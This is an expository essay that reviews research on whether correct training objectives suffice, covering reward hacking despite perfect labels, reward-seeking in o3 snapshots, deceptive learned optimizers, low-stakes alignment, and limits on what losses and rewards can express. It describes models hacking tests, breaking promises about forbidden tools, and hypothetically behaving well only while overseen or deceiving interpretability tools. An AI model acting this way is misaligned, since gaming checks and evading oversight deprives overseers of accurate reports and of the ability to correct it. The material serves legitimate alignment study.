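In all these cases, the world changed between training and testing. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a language model misbehave without such a change. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the only way to pass them all is to hack, by writing a special case that returns the wrong answer for that input.

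Azarbal and colleagues first told the model to pass the tests even if this took special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones, checking them by hand as well as with a second model, which had missed two or three hacks. This left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned one version of the model to reproduce these examples, including the reasoning, with the instruction to pass the tests still in the prompt. For another version they removed the instruction, which they call re-contextualization, so that the model learned to give the same responses without being asked to pass the tests at any cost.

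On new problems of the same type, the model trained with the instruction hacked less than before. The re-contextualized model hacked significantly more than before, even though every answer it had trained on was honest.

Their explanation is that training strengthens both the answer and the reasoning that leads to it. In half of the training examples, the model's reasoning mentioned the tests. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model found that the tests expected the wrong minimum of three numbers, considered adding a workaround, and then decided to write the correct function first. Although that example was labelled correctly, it gave the model practice in thinking about how to cheat.

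An invented example shows how this could outweigh the honest answers. Suppose the model's reasoning dwells on the tests 60% of the time with the instruction and 10% of the time without it. Suppose also that this kind of reasoning ends in a hack 40% of the time, and other reasoning does so 10% of the time. Before training, the model then hacks 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28% of the time with the instruction, as in the experiment, and 13% of the time without it. Removing the hacks leaves equal amounts of the two kinds of reasoning. If training on these answers made the model dwell on the tests half the time without the instruction, and changed nothing else, it would hack 25% of the time. Training on honest endings should also lower the 40% and 10% rates, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

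The results for other models are consistent with this. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot and so perhaps had less of the habit left to learn. In every model, re-contextualized training led to more hacking than ordinary training on the same data. This transfer between models is also evidence against a purely "subliminal" effect, which would pass through patterns that only closely related models pick up.

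The labels in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* were perfect for the final answers, but fine-tuning scored the model on reproducing every word. The loss therefore also rewarded it for dwelling on the tests when nobody had asked it to, so the objective was wrong for the response as a whole. A commenter also disputed that training and testing conditions were the same, since the researchers filtered out hacks only in training. The objection seems right, though most developers would also keep the good answers and discard the bad ones.

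Azarbal and colleagues have not tested training on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation for the increase. Several commenters asked for this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative. No one appears to have independently replicated the effect so far, and Azarbal and colleagues saw it only in this task and a multiple-choice variant of it. They also say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

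Ordinary reinforcement learning should be less vulnerable, because the model usually trains under the same prompt that produced its attempts. In the invented example, discarding hacks under an unchanged prompt would cut dwelling on the tests from 60% to 50%. Reasoning that often leads to cheating becomes less common when cheating is never rewarded. But even perfect grading of outcomes puts no such pressure on a bad habit of thought that happens to be harmless throughout training.

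### When the right answer is always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to a language-model version of CoinRun. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward for choosing A was correct every time, and the training data contained no factual or logical errors. The model still learned to choose answers by their position, and this shift carried over to kinds of questions it had not trained on.

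Sometimes the model's written reasoning supported the correct answer, but the model then chose the letter that training had rewarded. This complicates the lesson of the perfect-labels experiment, where the model's suspicious reasoning seemed to influence its answers. In these cases sound reasoning did not lead to the correct answer, so a developer who checked only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

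*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for models that solve hard science problems by guessing an answer and then checking it. A correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed it or derived it, and guessing is more likely to earn that reward than giving up. The paper offers this as a conjecture that a controlled training experiment could test. But if someone wants the derivation, a reward for the answer alone is incomplete. The multiple-choice case is better evidence about correct objectives because the designers wanted the right option and rewarded exactly that.

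### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, who mentored the perfect-labels project, rejects the idea, suggested by the phrase "wrong goal", that the system should have adopted the reward as its goal. He had argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), an essay he developed with Quintin Pope, that "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it". On this view, a designer should use reward to shape a system's habits of thought, not to state what it should want.

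The mathematics of a common training method supports the first part. A basic policy-gradient update follows the average of

*R*(*τ*) ∇ ln *π*(*τ*),

where *π*(*τ*) is the probability that the system produces attempt *τ*, *R*(*τ*) is the reward for it, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the system's parameters. The reward only sets how strongly each attempt gets reinforced. The system need not have any notion of reward, and the CoinRun actor presumably had none. The agent that followed the misleading bot even received its reward as an input and did not act on it.

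Turner counts the perfect-labels result as a success for his view, since he had suggested that correct labels might still produce bad behaviour. One commenter, Oliver Daniels, replied that researchers had widely discussed systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another commenter more usefully pointed out that training on a line of reasoning clearly makes the model write that reasoning more often, but may not strengthen the internal computation that originally produced it. Training makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, which could mean strengthening a different computation. The experiment tested only the model's words, so it did not directly test Turner's argument about computations.

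Even if Turner's argument is right, a system could still come to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers cause its behaviour.

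To change those beliefs, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles and textbooks. The documents for the first copy describe graders that reward one way of writing a loop in code, while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. The documents for the second copy reverse the two preferences. Write *G* for the grader's preference, *D* for the other authority's, and *f* for the first coding style. The measure is

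grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* wants *f* and *D* does not − rate of *f* when *D* wants *f* and *G* does not.

If a model merely wrote whichever style the documents mentioned most, both copies would behave alike and the gap would be zero. As a check, the researchers measured the gap in a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. For one coding style, it was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

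Over the o3 run, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The late snapshot's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. Whether the late snapshot kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or rewarding finishing the job.

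This fits Turner's account of training: if working out what the grader will reward tends to earn reward, training will reinforce it. But it is evidence against reading the essay's title as a forecast that trained systems will not pursue reward. Nobody verified that the rewards in the o3 run were correct, so the experiment is not direct evidence about correct objectives. Højmark and colleagues argue that a perfect grader would not remove the problem, since a model that behaves well to satisfy the grader might behave differently where nobody is grading.

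### An optimizer with its own objective

The most worrying argument that a correct objective is not enough comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who give the example of a maze agent that plans routes to red things. They argue that in varied environments, a system that searches for good plans may do better than one that relies on fixed responses, so training may produce systems that search. Training is based only on how such a system behaves, so it never directly checks the objective the system uses to rank its plans.

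Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing two highly capable systems. One does the task as its designers intended. The other pursues something else, but understands that its designers would shut it down if it behaved badly, so it behaves well for as long as they could stop it. Because the two act identically during training, no reward based on their behaviour can favour the first over the second, however well the designers have specified it.

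This is hard to fault as a claim about what rewards can distinguish, but it does not show which of the two systems training is more likely to produce. That again depends on inductive bias. The experiments on goal misgeneralization do not help much. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses learned optimizers, and an agent can run right without doing any search. Their formal test, even where it can be computed, checks only whether a goal predicts the behaviour. The o3 results suggest that a model's good conduct can depend on what it thinks graders reward. But Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and only the second would match the system that Shah and colleagues describe.

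The deceptive system may be easier to deal with than the CoinRun agent in one respect. The CoinRun agent contained no sign that the coin was the intended goal, but a system that hides its aims has to represent somewhere that its designers would object to them. Shah and colleagues suggest that tools for examining a network's internal computation, or other models trained to expose its flaws, might find that knowledge and penalize it. They add that a system might learn to deceive those tools too.

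### When mistakes can be undone

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano made the best case that a good objective is enough if training continues while the system is in use. He assumes that no single decision matters much, so people care only about how well the system does on average over a long time. Under these conditions, if the world changes and the system pursues the wrong goal, it will score poorly on a good objective, and training will correct it before the mistakes add up to much. Goal misgeneralization then does some harm but does not last.

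CoinRun fits this argument well. An agent that kept training after the coins moved would start missing rewards at once, and it would probably recover, since randomly placing coins in 2% of levels made so much difference. By the same argument, it matters a lot whether errors are reversible.

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment that tests whether correct rewards can teach a system the wrong goal. Their agent earned a point for each tree it chopped on a 10-by-10 grid, and it never stopped learning. The chance that a new tree appeared at each step depended on how many were left. It was about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first, the agent chopped so clumsily that chopping faster was always better. It then became good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there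 were six or fewer, and the trees grew back. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the chance to zero when no trees were left, and the agent never recovered.

So continued training on the right reward worked if the damage was reversible. But almost no single decision in this experiment looks high-stakes. Chopping one tree out of ten is harmless, and the catastrophe consists of ten such decisions in a row. To know that a setting is low-stakes, a designer has to know what many small errors would do together before the next correction. The agent was also learning from 256 copies of the grid at once, an advantage that people may not have.

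Continued training also requires continued scoring by the good objective, which may take a lot of resources. *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes designers who have a perfect reward signal but cannot practically consult it for every action. They train a less resource-intensive model to imitate it, so the system no longer learns from the correct objective and may find situations where the imitation is wrong.

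Another difficulty arises when a system can tell that it is being scored. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing a reward-seeking model for misbehaviour may only change its beliefs about what graders reward. Scoring a random sample of decisions would deal with this if the model could not tell which decisions were being scored. If it could, its average score would no longer measure its average behaviour.

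Finally, the argument assumes that the learner gets good at whatever it keeps training on. The bird trained on the designer's own reward the whole time and couldn't do any lasting harm, yet it never got good at finding worms.

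## How much of what people value can be put into a learner?

Autor and colleagues caution that "not all human objectives may be productively encoded" in training, even when people can state them precisely. For some objectives, no loss or reward expresses what people want. Others have a suitable loss, but training on it discards information that people may need later. Engineers can avoid both problems by keeping the objective out of training and applying it when a decision must be made. That works for the hospital, but a chatbot or an autonomous agent may lack what this approach requires.

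### Statistics that no loss rewards

A loss elicits a statistic if the average loss is lowest only when the learner reports the statistic's correct value. Squared error elicits the mean. Absolute error, the distance between output and truth, elicits the median, so it would lead a learner to report a 20% risk of pneumonia as zero. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that means, ratios of means and quantiles can all be elicited. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) describes research, including 2008 work by Lambert and colleagues, on which statistics a loss can create an incentive to predict.

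No loss function can train the hospital's program to report only how uncertain each diagnosis is, as measured by the variance *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the patient's risk of pneumonia. The variance is zero when the diagnosis is certain and reaches 0.25 when the risk is 50%. For a patient who certainly has pneumonia, the right report is zero, so the loss on a sick patient must be lowest at zero. The same holds for a healthy patient. Since every group consists of sick and healthy patients, reporting zero also gives the lowest average loss for any group, and the program would do best by claiming certainty about everybody.

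In general, a loss can elicit a statistic only if, whenever two distributions share a value of that statistic, every mixture of them shares it too. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) traces this condition to work by Osband in 1985.

The remedy is to train the network to report more information than the hospital wants. If it reports the probability *q*, the hospital can calculate *q*(1 − *q*) itself. For a quantity such as the length of a hospital stay, *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes that one can elicit the variance together with the mean. Engineers could train one output to predict the stay and another to predict its square. If a patient is equally likely to stay 2 days or 10, the outputs should be 6 and 52, and the variance is 52 − 6² = 16. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that one can similarly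 elicit a measure banks use, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, together with the cut-off that defines those cases.

This limit is fairly mild. The hospital can still get its measure of uncertainty, but it has to train the network to report probabilities and then calculate the measure from them.

### Tasks that no reward describes

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximizing a total of numerical rewards can capture any goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested it for Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's current situation and action but not on its history. They defined a task as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

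Their simplest example has two states and two actions. It could describe a robot guard that alternates between two rooms and can check or skip each one. Its owner is equally happy if it always checks both rooms, only the first, or only the second. The only unacceptable behaviour is to check neither.

Let *x* be the extra reward for checking the first room instead of skipping it, and *y* the extra reward for checking the second. Checking both rooms must earn the same as checking only the second, so *x* = 0. It must also earn the same as checking only the first, so *y* = 0. But then checking neither room earns just as much, so the reward does not rule out the one thing the owner wanted to prevent.

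Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable behaviours can earn different amounts as long as they all earn more than unacceptable ones. A small reward for each check then works. The robot will learn to check both rooms, which is acceptable, and the reward fails to capture only the owner's indifference between acceptable behaviours. She could also give the robot a one-step memory and penalize it for skipping two rooms in a row, which would express her preferences exactly. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, but in this task the robot has to remember only one fact.

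For finite environments, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the earlier paper gives only counterexamples for each type of task, not general conditions. The later paper derives such conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

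These results cover only what a reward can express, and Abel and colleagues leave learning for later work. A reward that expresses a task perfectly may still train an agent badly, as happened with the bird that was rewarded for eating worms.

### What training leaves of an objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective, however well someone has specified it. They divide the shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises because no setting of the model's parameters is ideal, estimation error because the training data are a finite and imperfect sample, and optimization error because training stops short of the best setting for those data. (They state that none of the errors can be negative, but the last one can, since stopping early sometimes improves performance on new cases.)

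This is right but doesn't establish much, because a model falls short if it makes even one avoidable mistake on one X-ray. Maier and colleagues go on to argue that nobody can tell in advance which shortfalls are harmless and which will become disastrous under strong optimization, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization. But being unable to tell whether a shortfall is harmful is not evidence that it is harmful.

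A more specific question is whether one can undo the effect of an objective after training on it. Autor and colleagues give conditions under which this is possible. Write the utilities as a matrix *U*, with a row for each decision and a column for each truth. By their first theorem, the best output *p* is *Uq* divided by its total, where *q* is the posterior. Their Theorem 2 states that if *U* has an inverse, then

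*q* = *U*⁻¹*p* / (the sum of the entries of *U*⁻¹*p*).

With one weight per class, this means dividing each output by its class's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A 50% output from the network trained with 99-to-1 weights then becomes a 1% risk again. The formula recovers what the network has learned if its outputs suit its loss. Autor and colleagues say that only a test can establish whether the recovered probabilities are calibrated.

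An inverse can exist and still be useless in practice. Suppose every patient has either pneumonia or bronchitis, and the right treatment is worth 1 while the treatment for the other disease is worth 0.4. A patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia gets an output of 62.9% for pneumonia, and one with a 20% chance gets 37.1%. If the wrong treatment were worth 0.99, those outputs would be 50.15% and 49.85%. The formula would still recover 80% and 20% from them, but an error of 0.3 percentage points in the output could change the recovered probability from 80% to 20%.

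### Two diseases with one treatment

If two treatments are identical, *U* has no inverse. Suppose there are three diseases, A, B and C, and the same drug treats A and B. Mistaking A for B or B for A does no harm, so the hospital gives that error a utility of 1, the same as a correct diagnosis. Confusing C with A or B has a utility of 0.

Consider two patients with these probabilities of A, B and C:

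(0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4).

The expected utilities of diagnosing A, B and C are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for both patients. Dividing by their total of 1.6 gives the same best output in each case:

(0.375, 0.375, 0.25).

Nothing is wrong yet, because both patients should get the same drug. But suppose researchers later find a separate, better drug for each disease and the old one goes out of use. A hospital that still had the original probabilities would treat the first patient for A and the second for B, and be right half the time. A hospital with only the outputs could not tell the patients apart. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, their pooled probabilities are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so its best option would be to treat everyone for C and be right 40% of the time. Autor and colleagues note that one can recalibrate the outputs by comparing them with actual diagnoses, but this recovers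 only the pooled probabilities.

The network's inner layers, as well as its outputs, may fail to distinguish A from B. With this table of utilities, any given output produces the same loss for a patient with A as for a patient with B, so training gives the network no incentive to learn the difference. Unlike the dampened incentives in the pneumonia experiments, this problem affects even a network that learns everything its loss rewards.

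The hospital could retrain the network, since its records still show who had A and who had B. But it would have to keep the records, pay for the training and notice that its objective had changed. If it had trained the network with an ordinary loss, it would only need a new table of utilities.

### What it takes to decide later

To apply an objective after training, the hospital needs a probability for each diagnosis, a known severity for each kind of error, and a decision that comes after the prediction. Open-ended language models do not obviously have any of these.

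A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but this is not the probability that its answer is true or acceptable, because the same fact can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. One can ask the model how confident it is, but even the model that Damani and colleagues trained to report its confidence accurately had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. It is also harder to state how bad each mistake is. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers on the difficulty of assigning a penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a household robot could do thousands of such things. Finally, when a model writes an answer, it predicts words and decides what to tell the user in the same step.

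Gans points out that parts of these systems still fit the hospital's pattern. Developers often add a scorer, a separate model that estimates whether a draft answer is acceptable. The system can then show the draft, refuse, try again or pass the case to a person. The answer is either acceptable or not, the scorer can output a probability that it is, and the system decides what to do in a separate step.

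Suppose the penalty is 19 for showing an unacceptable answer, 1 for refusing to show an acceptable one, and 0.3 for a human review. If a draft has probability *q* of being acceptable, the average penalty is 19(1 − *q*) for showing it and *q* for refusing. The system should refuse when *q* is below 30%, show the draft when *q* is above about 98.4%, and ask a person in between. If the developer later raises the penalty for an unacceptable answer to 99, the upper cut-off rises to about 99.7% without retraining the scorer. Gans therefore recommends training scorers with a strictly proper loss and using the penalties to set the cut-offs.

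Someone still has to define "acceptable". If the scorer learned from labels that didn't distinguish rude answers from dangerous ones, no cut-off could separate them later, just as no calculation could separate diseases A and B.

### Putting preferences into the model

Developers also change the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Gans treats this as a way of building preferences into training and analyses the standard version, in which training maximizes

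E[*r*(*z*)] − *λ* × KL(*π*, *π*₀),

where *r*(*z*) is the reward for answer *z*, *π* and *π*₀ are the new and original models' probabilities for each answer, and KL is a standard measure of how far *π* has moved from *π*₀. The solution is

*π*(*z*) ∝ *π*₀(*z*) exp(*r*(*z*)/*λ*).

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller *λ* makes these factors differ more.

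Gans's Theorem 4 shows that the trained model does at least as well as the original in the favourable case, where the reward equals the true probability that an answer is acceptable and the objective always favours more acceptable answers. But the theorem compares the trained model with the original model's unfiltered answers, so it doesn't show that training on preferences beats drawing several answers from the original model and picking the best.

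Theorem 5 makes that comparison when people want different things at different times. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a medical question, each half the time. One scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, while the other scores 0.4 and 0.9. The developer trains with *λ* = 0.1 and weights of 80% on helpfulness and 20% on caution. Some users want 20% on helpfulness and 80% on caution. The formula above gives these average scores.

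| Method | Score with the training weights | Score with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no selection | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Model trained on preferences | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Best answer picked afterwards, using each user's weights | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Training brings the model close to the best possible score for the users it targets but makes it worse than the original model for other users. Gans calls this loss a capability tax.

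The theorem assumes a selector that can see every possible answer and knows each user's weights. Such a selector can never do worse, so the practical question is how hard it is to find good answers by sampling. If the original model gave the cautious answer only once in 100 attempts, it would take 69 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it. After the training in this example, the answer would come up about once in 1,630 attempts, and an even chance would take about 1,130. The formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so in principle one could reverse the training, as with the nearly interchangeable treatments, but recovering a rare answer might be impractical.

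Sampling takes a lot of compute even before such training. Gans describes training on preferences as doing in advance a search that would otherwise happen at the moment of use, which makes sense when users need quick answers and a system can draw only a few samples. When the objective may change and there is enough compute to draw more samples, he favours leaving the model broad and selecting among its outputs afterwards. His argument for language models is purely theoretical, and experiments would have to establish how many samples real tasks need.

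Gans also considers a flawed reward, *αq* + (1 − *α*)*s*, where *q* is the true acceptability of an answer and *s* is an irrelevant quality that raters happened to like. Proposition 6 shows how training amplifies the irrelevant part along with the rest. Suppose a plain answer has *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, a flattering one has *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, and *α* = 0.5. The plain answer then gets a reward of 0.55 and the flattering one gets 0.70. If the original model gives each answer half the time, average acceptability starts at 0.70. It falls to 0.69 after gentle training with *λ* = 1, and to 0.52 after stronger training with *λ* = 0.05.

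Gans suggests a larger *λ* as a precaution when developers have to train on preferences. But postponing the choice would not remove this flaw, because a selector that used the same reward would pick the flattering answer over the other one every time.

### When the objective must cover every outcome

It is even harder to specify an objective for agents that take many actions in the world. One could score each action before allowing it, but Shah and colleagues' agent cut down all its trees one at a time, and each cut looked harmless. An objective that scores whole outcomes avoids this problem, but it has to score correctly any outcome the agent might bring about.

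Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences such an objective would need. In their model, a designer has a true reward over outcomes but can only give the agent a proxy. The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for the proxy. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is an untrained robot that moves at random and falls over, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

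Their Theorem 1 states that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/*a*) × *D*

bits of information about the true reward. Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could achieve it, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most achievable outcome. *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer among those an arbitrary objective would lead to. The designer does not know which outcomes will be achievable, so describing one good outcome is not enough. The proxy needs something like a list of alternatives, and 1/*a* is roughly how long that list must be.

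In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time, and each outcome is achievable in one environment in a million. *D* is then 8.5 bits, and the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits, which is only about a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for an agent that maintains a company's software by suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives the formula, but the prohibitive figure depends on these estimates, which they offer as illustrations.

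The answer also depends on how far the agent can generalize. Theorem 1 assumes that the agent can't learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's, so an agent that knew one blackout was bad couldn't infer that the next would be too. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would still be long if all the outcomes in a group were achievable in the same environments. But a broad group such as "the electricity stays on" might contain an outcome achievable in almost every environment. The factor 1/*a* would then be close to 1, and the million-fold increase would disappear.

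The theorem is about proxies, and it sets a minimum on how much a designer must specify in advance. It does not imply that a perfectly correct reward would be dangerous. An agent that found the best plan for the true reward would do as well as anyone could.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the number of bits, there is some proxy that lets an agent do better than an untrained policy if the agent optimizes it gently enough. The proof doesn't specify how gentle is enough, and holding an agent back also limits what it can achieve.

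A designer might do better by not fixing the proxy in advance. The theorems assume that she specifies it before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that she could instead give feedback as she watches the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. For an agent, this comes closest to the hospital's practice of applying its costs afterwards, because people would only have to judge the situations that arise. The agent would have to recognise when it is unsure and ask before doing anything irreversible. Marklund and colleagues have not proved when such feedback would prevent a catastrophe, and they leave open whether their results apply to systems that developers train, freeze and then deploy, since a frozen system need not be optimizing any objective.
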